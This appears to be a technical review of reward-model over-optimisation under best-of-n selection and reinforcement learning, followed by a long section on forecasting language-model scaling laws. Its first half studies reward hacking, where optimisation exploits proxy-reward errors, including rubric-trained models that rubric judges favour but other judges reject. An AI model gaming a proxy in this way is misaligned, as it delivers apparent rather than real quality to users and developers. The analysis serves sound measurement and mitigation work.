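Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the original model, then some new policy (a rule for choosing answers) has a mean proxy score as high as one likes and a divergence from the original model as close to zero as one likes. They construct this policy by raising the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t. This raises the mean score by roughly c or more and adds at most about (c/t)·ln(1/S(t)) nats of divergence, where S is the survival function of the score. A heavy tail means that ln(1/S(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the added divergence goes to zero as t grows. If V is light-tailed, such a small change can't raise its mean noticeably. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to this loss of all the benefit from optimising, not to a catastrophe in the ordinary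 sense.

If scores follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a policy can raise the mean by 10 while diverging very little from the original distribution. The divergence is about 0.1 nats if the added probability goes to values above 1,000, and 0.0002 nats if it goes to values above a million. Raising the mean of a standard Gaussian by 10 requires 50 nats. But values above 1,000 have a probability of about one in a billion under the original Student-t, so somebody would first have to find answers that score that high. The theorem guarantees that the policy exists, but not that training reaches it, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase the score and the divergence together.

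Another pair of their theorems is closer to best-of-n. These theorems describe the expected true value of answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t, as t goes to infinity, assuming that V and X are independent.

- It returns to the mean of V if X is subexponential (when the sum of two draws is very large, one draw is almost always responsible) and V's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t.
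- It goes to infinity if S(t + 1)/S(t) goes to zero, where S is now the survival function of X, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit.

A very high score s could come from V = 0 with an error of s, or from V = 1 with an error of s − 1. If the error is standard Gaussian, the second error is e^(s − ½) times as likely as the first, so an extreme score is strong evidence of high value. If the error has a power-law tail with exponent 3, the second error is only 1.04 times as likely at s = 100, and the ratio approaches 1 as s grows, so an extreme score gives almost no information about V. The rest of the proof for heavy tails shows that cases where V is very large are too rare to change the average.

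*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies true values with an upper limit, which is more realistic for the quality of an answer. Under unlimited selection with independent errors, the true value approaches its maximum if the errors are Gaussian and its average if they are heavy-tailed. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levels off between the average and the maximum.

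This affects another theorem by Kwa and colleagues, about training that maximises the mean proxy score minus β times the divergence. They claim that the true value rises without bound as β goes to zero if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V is unbounded. Laplace errors are light-tailed by their definition, but if V is standard normal and the errors are Laplace with scale b, the expected true value only approaches 1/b as β falls towards b, and below b no optimal policy exists. The theorem needs errors with tails lighter than any exponential.

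Independence requires more than an error that averages zero at every true value V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average for every V, yet the highest scores all go to mediocre answers and the expected true value returns to zero. If Gaussian errors are largest for bad answers, strong selection can do worse than random choice. When Gui and colleagues simulated this, selection failed in one case even though the proxy's rank accuracy was 0.83. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs worst cases in which the shortfall from a good policy is at least proportional to ε√n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error.

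### A disastrous limit at finite n

Suppose the true value V is standard normal and the proxy is exact except for a fraction q = 0.001 of answers, which have huge positive errors. These errors are independent of V and vary far more than true values do. If none of the n candidates has a huge error, selection finds the best one. Otherwise, it picks an answer whose expected true value is 0. The expected true value of the selected answer is (1 − q)^n · m_n, where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal values.

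| n | Divergence (nats) | Chance of a huge error among the candidates | Expected true value with a perfect proxy | Expected true value with this proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 1.77 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 99.995% | 3.85 | 0.0002 |

The peak, 2.28, comes at about n = 130. A developer who stops at n = 16 or n = 100 gets nearly the full benefit of a proxy that is worthless in the limit. If huge errors affected one answer in a million, the peak would move to about n = 50,000.

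The result also depends on the spread of the huge errors. If they were all exactly the same size, selection among the affected answers would depend on V, and the expected true value at n = 10,000 would be about 1.5 instead of zero.

Different error distributions can also lead to the same limit at very different speeds. Gui and colleagues show that with Student-t errors and bounded true values, the expected true value of the selected answer returns to the average at a rate of n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512, n^(−1/ν) is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30. It falls to 0.1 at n ≈ 316 for ν = 2.5 and at n = 10^30 for ν = 30. In their simulations up to n = 512, selection became harmful for every ν up to 6 but never for ν = 30, though the theorem predicts the same limit for all of them.

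For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores are Gaussian, right answers score higher on average and wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. Setting the two expected maxima equal, they estimate that wrong answers catch up near

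n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)]

With a difference in means of 1, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25, and 5 × 10^21 if they differ by 0.1. Small errors in the estimated standard deviations therefore make the forecast useless.

The formula also replaces m_n with its limiting form √(2 ln n), which is too high at practical sizes. If right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores have standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, the expected maxima meet at about 37,000 answers, 12 times as many as the formula predicts. Accuracy has by then fallen back to about 50%, the same as picking at random, so it peaks at a much smaller n, and Yano and colleagues note that n* isn't the best n.

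### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text both looked close to Gaussian, which is a light-tailed distribution. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The tests measured the whole score, which combines true value and error, but if the score is light-tailed then the error probably is too, because it would be an unusual coincidence for heavy tails in both parts to cancel out.

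A sample of this size is too small to rule out huge errors under strong selection. If none of the 16,000 Llama sequences had a huge error, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such errors at about one in 5,300, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance that at least one candidate has a huge error is 1.9% in best-of-100 and 61% in best-of-5,000.

A direct search for token sequences that Starling would score highly found a best score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. Llama would produce that best sequence with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would raise the mean score by only 0.02, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13 nats. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence at n ≈ 1.7 million, with a far larger gain. This is decent evidence that a policy can't raise Starling's mean score much at low divergence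 by occasionally giving a very high-scoring answer. However, a stronger search might find a sequence that makes this possible, and both reward models tested are small by 2026 standards.

### Measured curves

The classic experiment is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of human judges and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised against the proxies and measured the gold score. With d = √K, the gold score for best-of-n followed

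R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, a real advance prediction and a rare one in this field.

On this curve, the gain declines very slowly as n increases past the peak. If the peak is at n = 1,000, half the gain remains at about 80 million samples, and it doesn't all disappear until about 50 billion. In the example with one huge error in 1,000, the gain disappeared within a hundredfold increase past the peak. A developer who overshoots the peak by a factor of ten loses very little of the gain on this curve, but half or more of it in that example.

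Independent Gaussian noise can't explain any decline in true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error and value are dependent, though they can't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's models.

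Results from experiments with newer models are mixed. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. √(ln M) rises by only 40% as M increases from 600 to 300,000. The fit is very good (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but ln M fits that proxy almost as well (0.990), so the data support slow growth more clearly than the exact formula.

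Gui and colleagues found that performance rarely declined as the number of answers per problem, n, increased. They generated 256 answers per problem on two maths benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and scored them with four reward models. Accuracy never fell significantly when the reward models were given both question and answer. When one of the models, Tulu, was given only the answers to MATH-500, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. Gui and colleagues also examined public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, and found declines only in code generation.

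Other papers have found declines at ordinary sample sizes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance rose and then fell on GSM8K, where Gui and colleagues saw no such decline, so the benchmark alone doesn't determine the outcome. Lowering the scores of atypical answers removed the decline. For models that control robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that selection increasingly favoured overrated actions as n grew to 75. Choosing randomly among high-scoring actions helped only modestly.

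With a good reward model and n in the tens or low hundreds, selection therefore usually seems to be on the rising part of the curve or near its top. Exceptions are common enough that a developer should check for them.

### Finding the peak

The check needs a pool of N answers per prompt with known true values. Sort a prompt's answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and call their true values v_1, …, v_N. The estimated value of best-of-n is the sum of

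v_i · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

over i from n to N, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This averages over every possible subset of n answers, so one pool gives the whole curve up to N. Near n = N, though, each prompt contributes little more than its single top-scoring answer, and only more prompts can reduce the noise.

The curve depends on how well the proxy works among the highest-scoring answers. With n = 64, 47% of selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, while an ordinary accuracy test gives that region 1% of the weight. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute over-optimisation to reward models that can't tell excellent answers from merely great ones. Answers this good are rare in a model's own output, so they took examples from stronger models and used them to write better scoring criteria.

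Gui and colleagues prove that, under best-of-n sampling, the curve of average true value against n has no more turning points than the curve of average true value against score rank. If the score-rank curve has only one peak, a developer can stop at the first n where another sample no longer raises average true value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same idea to tune n. Neither approach justifies extrapolating to larger n. If two proxies behave identically except in the top share δ of scores, their results at n differ by at most nδ times the range of true values. A defect confined to the top millionth of scores would therefore almost certainly go unnoticed in a pool of 1,000 samples, but it could determine the result at n = 10 million.

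### Whether reinforcement learning reaches further

Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was, because the density n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n. This rules out the low-KL heavy-tailed construction at any ordinary n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that when scores have tails like e^(−x^θ), their mean under best-of-n grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ), and concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But this bound limits only the size of the proxy score. If θ < 1 for the errors, they are still heavy-tailed, and by Gui and colleagues' theorem the mean of a bounded true value returns to its original average as n grows.

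Reinforcement learning has no such cap. It changes the model in many small steps to raise the expected score, and each step starts from the policy the last one produced, so answers the original model would almost never give can become common. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy's divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only as ln n. Best-of-n would need about 10^22 samples per answer to reach a divergence of 50 nats, so no sampling experiment can test what happens at that divergence.

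An optimisation method that produces more divergence doesn't necessarily do proportionally more harm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and its gold score followed a different curve, R = d(α − β ln d). When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. They warn against using divergence to compare different methods. They also found that penalising divergence acted like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they thought this might depend on their training settings.

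Aouad and colleagues report that their √(ln M) law also holds for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but they simulated the training by reweighting the same 8,192 answers per prompt. Reweighting limits the divergence to at most ln 8,192 = 9.0 nats and can't produce new answers, so the result is weak evidence about real training.

Recent training runs show over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same kind without the rubrics preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so stronger grading didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found, on tasks outside the training domain, the same rise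 and decline that Gao and colleagues had measured. A best-of-n test on the original model wouldn't reliably have predicted either result, because the trained model's answers may lie far outside any pool of answers the original could supply. Developers who train against a proxy need to measure true value at checkpoints during training, using judgements that aren't built into the proxy.

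## Extrapolating a scaling law to a larger training run

Gao and colleagues could test their over-optimisation formula at n = 60,000 because drawing extra samples takes little compute. A developer who fits a scaling law to small pre-training runs and extends it to a much larger one can't test the extrapolation so easily, because the decisive test comes only after the large run has been paid for and finished.

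The usual forecast predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D, using the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b. The five unknowns, E, A, B, a and b, are fitted to smaller pilot runs. E is the floor, and the excess loss, L − E, is the part that more parameters and data can remove. Forecasts mostly go wrong because the fitted floor is wrong or because the excess loss stops falling at the rate it had in the pilot runs.

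### The procedure

1. Choose pilot runs that cover a wide range on a log scale, and vary model size and data separately. If every pilot uses 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise together and the fit can barely distinguish A/N^a from B/D^b. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) matches each unknown to the runs that determine it. The floor needs large models with plentiful data, and the size exponent a needs models of many sizes that all have plentiful data.
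2. Tune the learning rate, batch size and warm-up (the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises to its full value) for each run. Settings copied from one size to another make some pilots look worse than they should, which tilts the fitted curve.
3. Fit the floor and the exponents together. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe the standard method, which starts a local search from every point on a grid of initial guesses and keeps the fit with the smallest error. The search can miss the best fit, and very different fits can be almost equally good.
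4. Hold out the largest pilots, predict their losses from the others and compare. The error should be a percentage of the excess loss, because the floor usually makes up most of the total loss and makes any forecast look accurate.
5. State the range of validity. This includes the largest jump in size that the held-out runs tested, and the conditions that must stay the same, such as the data mixture, the architecture and the way of splitting text into tokens.

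### A falling local exponent

Suppose the excess loss is x^(−0.5) + 0.2x^(−0.1), where x is the model's size relative to the smallest pilot. The first term is five times the second at x = 1, but it shrinks faster, and the two are equal at a crossover scale of about x = 56. The local exponent falls from 0.43 at x = 1 to 0.28 at x = 100 and 0.14 at x = 10,000, and it approaches 0.1 as x grows. The table gives several forecasts of the excess loss at x = 10,000 from pilots no larger than x = 100.

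| Method | Excess loss at x = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Power law through x = 1 and 100, floor known | 0.043 |
| Power law through x = 10 and 100, floor known | 0.051 |
| Power law plus unknown floor, through x = 1, 10 and 100 | 0.111 |
| True value | 0.090 |

The plain power law forecasts less than half the true excess loss, because it keeps falling at the pilots' average rate. Fitting it to only the two larger pilots helps a little. Adding an unknown floor makes the forecast too high, because most of the slow second term gets fitted as a constant. The fitted floor is 0.096 too high, which puts it above the loss the model reaches at x = 10,000. Between x = 1 and x = 100, this curve stays within 0.003 of the true loss, so the error is almost undetectable from the pilots.

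A held-out run catches the first mistake more easily than the second. A plain power law through x = 1 and 10 predicts 0.188 at x = 100, where the true value is 0.226. A curve with an unknown floor through x = 1, 3.2 and 10 predicts 0.233, only 3% too high. If the true floor is 1.7, the predicted total loss is 1.933 and the true total is 1.926, a 0.4% error that would please most developers. At x = 10,000, the same curve's prediction of the loss above the floor is 40% too high. Success at ten times the largest fitted size is weak evidence about a thousand times that size.

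### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The best-known dispute about scaling laws was over how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with compute C fixed, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Under the usual formula, the best model size grows as C^η, where η = b/(a + b) is the allocation exponent. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated η at 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it at 0.50 and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly.

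With 1,000 times as much compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 155 times larger and uses 6.5 times as much data, while Chinchilla's rule multiplies both by 32. Suppose the two rules agree at the pilot scale, Chinchilla's is right, and a and b are both 1/3. Kaplan's rule then gives 14% more excess loss than necessary at the larger scale, and Chinchilla's rule could reach the same loss with 45% of the compute.

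Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same learning-rate schedule for runs of different lengths. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of it to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the embedding parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers. These make up most of a very small model but only a few per cent of a large one.

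A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with 4 layers of width 128 has 0.79 million parameters without embeddings and 7.2 million with them. A model with 48 layers of width 1,600 has 1.47 billion without embeddings and 1.55 billion with them. The larger model therefore has 1,875 times as many parameters as the smaller one if embeddings are excluded, but only 215 times as many if they are included. Suppose the loss depends on the total count, with a and b again both 1/3, so that the true η is 0.50. An analyst who omits embeddings from both the parameter count and the compute will find that the optimal amount of data grows only 16-fold from the smaller model to the larger. The measured exponent is then ln 1,875/ln(1,875 × 16) = 0.73. The exact match with Kaplan's figure is a coincidence, since a different range of sizes would give a different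 exponent. The bias disappears in the limit, where embeddings are a negligible share of the model.

Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected its three causes one by one: omitting the compute used by the model's last layer, a warm-up too long for small models, and optimiser settings that didn't change with scale. The warm-up in Kaplan's runs lasted 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should train on only 0.2 billion tokens in total. After all three corrections, the result agreed closely with Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues also found that careful learning-rate decay wasn't essential, contrary to Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation.

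Chinchilla's own analysis contained a mistake too. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, and the one that fitted the full formula gave a data exponent b of 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a published figure and got 0.37. With a close to 0.35, this raises η from about 0.45 to 0.51, in line with the other two methods. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, the original parameters fitted the recovered data poorly, and the confidence intervals were implausibly narrow because the optimiser stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals this narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500.

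### Separating real drift from badly tuned runs

These corrections explain most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50, but they don't establish that η is the same at every scale. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) analyses how real drift and poor tuning each affect η. It is a new preprint, so its results warrant more caution than those of the older replications.

If a formula has one power of N and one power of D, η is constant. Real drift in η is possible only if the formula has more than one power of N or of D. For example, when the training data mix several subjects that models learn at different rates, the quickly learned subjects soon contribute little to the remaining loss. The effective data exponent then falls, which lowers η and shifts the best split of compute towards data. Several positive size terms with different exponents raise η instead.

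Poor tuning can look like either kind of drift. When a developer tunes the learning rate at one model size and reuses it at others, the excess loss grows roughly as the square of the distance, on a log scale, between the reused rate and the best one. If the best rate changes steadily with the log of model size, and a tenfold change in size adds 1% to the loss, a hundredfold change adds about 4%.

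The direction of the resulting error depends on which pilot run was tuned. For a power law fitted to pilot runs at x = 1 and x = 100, the forecast excess loss at x = 10,000 is the square of the value at 100 divided by the value at 1. Tuning at x = 100 and reusing the settings at x = 1 therefore lowers the forecast by about 4%, while tuning at x = 1 and reusing them at x = 100 raises it by about 8%.

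Zhao and Ren tested their approach on the 245 Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. They fitted to the runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters and held out the 24 runs of larger models. They also used each fit to choose among existing runs with similar compute, then measured how far the chosen run's loss was above the lowest in its group. The fourth column of the table shows this gap when they chose the run nearest to the fit's recommended size, and the last column shows it when they chose the run with the lowest predicted loss.

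| Fit to the smaller models | η | Error on held-out runs with loss up to 3.15 / on all 24 | Extra loss, choosing by size | Extra loss, choosing by predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, all 221 runs | 0.67 | 1.92% / 1.96% | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| Power law, 205 runs with loss up to 3.15 | 0.56 | 1.34% / 2.34% | 0.039 | 0.014 |
| Quadratic in ln N and ln D, same 205 runs | 0.53 | 0.79% / 1.86% | 0.071 | 0.007 |

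A power law fitted to runs of all sizes with losses up to 3.15 gives η = 0.48, so dropping the high-loss runs moved the pilot estimate most of the way to that value. Zhao and Ren consider this consistent with an upward bias from uncalibrated training settings. But the recovered data contain only N, D and the loss, with no learning rates, and a short run can have a high loss even if it was perfectly tuned. Filtering runs by loss also selects on the quantity the fit is meant to predict.

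The filter reduced the power law's error on the 23 held-out runs that passed it, but raised the error on the one run that failed it by enough to make the average over all 24 worse. The quadratic predicted losses best but was worse than the filtered power law at choosing a model size directly. The quadratic also has no floor, so if it is extrapolated far enough, its forecast loss must either turn upwards or fall without limit. The 90% intervals, such as 0.664 to 0.678 for the first row, cover only errors in reading points off the published figure, not the much larger uncertainty about which runs and which formula to use.

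A developer with access to the training code can separate the two causes by retuning the smallest and largest pilot runs, each at its own size. If the curvature disappears, poor tuning caused it. Any curvature that remains may reflect real drift, provided that the parameter and compute counts include everything.

### Why many runs of similar size don't reveal the curve

Zhao and Ren derive a formula for the part of the excess loss that depends on model size. In their idealised model, a network learns the patterns in its data in order of importance, and a larger network gets further down the list. The result is

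A₀/N^a + A₁/N^(a+d₁) − A₂/N^(a+d₂)

plus a remainder that shrinks faster. In the main case the constants A₀, A₁ and A₂ are positive and d₂ is larger than d₁. The first term comes from the long tail of unimportant patterns and dominates in the limit. The second corrects for the tail not being an exact power law, and the third for the gradual way a finite network stops resolving patterns. Because the corrections have opposite signs, the local exponent can start below its limit, rise above it and then sink back. Pilots can therefore make the limiting exponent look either too low or too high.

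For their test on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, Zhao and Ren set d₁ to 0.125. At that value, a model has to be 256 times larger for the second term to halve relative to the first. Their pilots ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a factor of 20, over which the second term's relative size falls by only 31%. In that range, its effect is hard to distinguish from that of a slightly larger first term with a slightly different exponent.

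More runs in the same range reduce the noise but leave the two terms almost indistinguishable. Zhao and Ren prove that the strength of the least visible combination of parameters is at most proportional to the square of the range on a log scale times the square root of the number of runs. If the bound is close to the truth, doubling the log range, from a factor of 20 to a factor of 400, helps about as much as 16 times as many runs. Extra checkpoints from the same few runs help even less, because their errors aren't independent.

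In the earlier example, fitting a power law plus an unknown floor to pilots at x = 50, 71 and 100 gives an unstable forecast. Changing the largest pilot's loss by 0.002 in either direction makes the forecast at x = 10,000 range from 0.007 to 0.152. With pilots at x = 1, 10 and 100, the same change makes it range only from 0.107 to 0.115. Spreading the pilots over a wider range makes the forecast stable, but it is still above the true value of 0.090 because the formula is wrong.

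Zhao and Ren fitted a scaling law to the five smallest Pythia models and used it to predict the loss of the three largest, which have up to 12 billion parameters. They measured loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, for models trained on a standard dataset and for models trained on a version without duplicate documents.

| Formula | Error on pilots | Held-out error, standard data | Held-out error, deduplicated data |
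|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (2 parameters) | 4.7% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| Power law plus floor (3 parameters) | 2.7% | 5.89% | 10.2% |
| Expansion with both corrections (5 parameters) | 2.1% | 33.4% | 23.3% |

Zhao and Ren's own expansion fitted the pilots best but predicted worst on the standard data. The 5.89% in their abstract comes from an ordinary power law with a floor. These results support their argument about narrow ranges but give no evidence that the extra terms describe real models. The test is also limited, since the largest held-out model is less than nine times the size of the largest pilot, and LAMBADA covers one narrow skill. They cite Meng and colleagues (2026) for both the same ambiguity and the remedy, which is to use a wider range of pilot sizes.

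Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much forecasts from equally good fits can differ. They used four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. For each set, they found the standard five-parameter fit. They then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well and gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146.

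Excess loss falls slowly with compute, so these factors correspond to smaller differences in excess loss. If excess loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute, it differs by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.3. Part of the disagreement also comes from searches that missed the best fit. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, and better fits would leave less room for alternatives.

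To find the lowest possible error, the algorithm divides the parameter space into boxes. After a change of variables, raising any parameter can only raise the predicted losses in the training data, so two opposite corners of a box bound every prediction inside it. If the most favourable predictions within those bounds fit worse than the best curve found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and continues.

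Better searching doesn't remove the ambiguity. In a synthetic example, two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 75 in compute. A 1% tolerance is strict by ordinary statistical standards. For a five-parameter least-squares fit to 50 runs, a 95% confidence region includes curves with squared errors up to about 27% above the minimum. The comparison is rough because Mlodozeniec and Frei use a somewhat different error measure. One of their four sets of runs comes from the Delphi project, whose report is titled *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*. Forecasts that far past the fit may well succeed, but a good fit to the pilot runs isn't enough to identify which ones will.

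### Breaks beyond the pilots

Sums of positive power laws can only flatten on log-log axes as size grows. Some measured curves steepen instead, or change slope over a short range. Caballero and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such curves by joining power laws smoothly. With one break, the excess loss is

k·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here k is a constant, d is the size at which the break occurs, and f sets how gradual the break is. The local exponent is close to c₀ well below d and close to c₀ + c₁ well above d.

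Suppose the largest pilot run is at x = 100 and the exponent drops by 0.2 at a break located at d = 1,000. If the break is gradual (f = 1), the excess loss at x = 100 is 2% higher than it would be without a break, which careful measurements might detect. If the break is sharp (f = 0.1), the difference is less than one part in a billion. By x = 10,000, either break has raised the excess loss by about 60%. No fitting method can find the sharp break from the pilot runs, so anticipating it requires a larger run or a good theory of when breaks happen.

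Smaller models in other fields show such breaks. *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) trained networks to predict how physical systems respond to inputs. It concluded that one couldn't use runs with fewer than 10,000 data points to predict the errors achievable with more data.

A break can also come from the measuring or training process. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, Čadež and Kim (2025) trained networks to infer three physical quantities from simulated images of a magnetic material, using 224 to 114,688 training images. The loss followed power laws up to about 28,672 images and then departed from them. For one quantity, they attribute the departure to the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic. For the other two, progress slowed. The large models' losses in their experiments also fluctuated as the dataset grew when the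 learning rate was fixed. Lowering the rate during training revealed a regular power law over a wide range.

Their exponents also varied, with the data exponent for one of the three quantities ranging from 0.8 to 1.8 depending on network size. These values don't apply to language models, whose exponents are typically far lower and whose task is very different. But even on the same task, an exponent measured on one small network would have been a poor guide to larger networks.

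### Whether the exponents are universal

If theory could determine the exponents, developers would have to estimate only the floor and the coefficients, and most of these problems would be easier. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that theory can do this for current language models. It hypothesizes that the data and the details of the architecture affect the coefficients but not the exponents.

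Three mechanisms have been proposed to explain how loss falls with training data, width and depth. The first is softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are sharply peaked, softmax makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. Training time is proportional to the dataset size, D, if the learning rate is suitable and the model makes one pass over the data. The second mechanism is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and the resulting interference falls as 1/width. The third is that layers that do similar work average out each other's errors, which gives a term in the loss proportional to 1/depth.

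The number of parameters is about 12 × width² × depth. For a given number, the best ratio of width to depth is constant, so both grow as N^(1/3) and the loss becomes

L = E + A/N^(1/3) + B/D^(1/3)

The best N and D then both grow as C^(1/2), as in Chinchilla, and the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6), so halving the excess loss takes 64 times as much compute.

Liu and Gore found that this form fitted the Chinchilla and Farseer model families well. For Pythia, they fitted separate terms for training time, width and depth, which also agreed with the data. Chinchilla's data exponents, 0.28 in the original analysis and 0.37 in the replication, lie on either side of 1/3. But Liu and Gore left out runs with too little data because those clearly didn't follow the limiting form, and they acknowledge that Pythia's range of sizes is too narrow to support strong conclusions about width and depth. Good fits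 also don't rule out other exponents. *Practical Scaling Laws* fitted the Chinchilla data with two terms that shrink as the amount of data grows, with exponents of 1.295 and 0.182. If that is right, the local exponent falls well below 1/3, towards 0.182, as data increases.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the data exponent from two measurements of the text itself. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its limit as n^(−γ).

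With P training tokens, sampling noise in a measured correlation is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance where n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), which is n = P^(1/(2β)). If the model uses everything within that distance efficiently, its excess loss is about n^(−γ), or

P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ at 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and 0.265 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They report that the predicted exponents agree well with the learning curves of small GPT-2 and Llama-style models trained on each dataset. The formula has no parameter to adjust to those curves, so this agreement is stronger evidence than an ordinary fit would be. But estimating γ requires a well-trained model. The theory also assumes that the model learns quickly within the usable distance, which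 Cagnetta and colleagues expect not to hold for shallow networks.

The two theories overlap only partly. Cagnetta and colleagues study training in which data is the only limit, whereas Liu and Gore focus on large runs that use each token about once. Liu and Gore also predict how loss depends on width, depth and compute, and suggest that extra optimisation steps could keep lowering the loss even when they reuse data. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula covers none of this, but it does predict that the data a model needs before it can use a context of length n is proportional to n^(2β). When they rescaled the learning curves for different context lengths accordingly, the curves nearly coincided.

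Where both theories apply, they conflict unless γ/(2β) equals 1/3. Given the measured values of γ, they would agree only if β were about 0.49 for TinyStories and 0.40 for WikiText. A direct test would train the same architecture for one pass through each of several large datasets with very different values of γ/(2β). Liu and Gore predict parallel lines on a log-log plot of excess loss against data, while Cagnetta and colleagues predict a different slope for each dataset, which can be calculated in advance.

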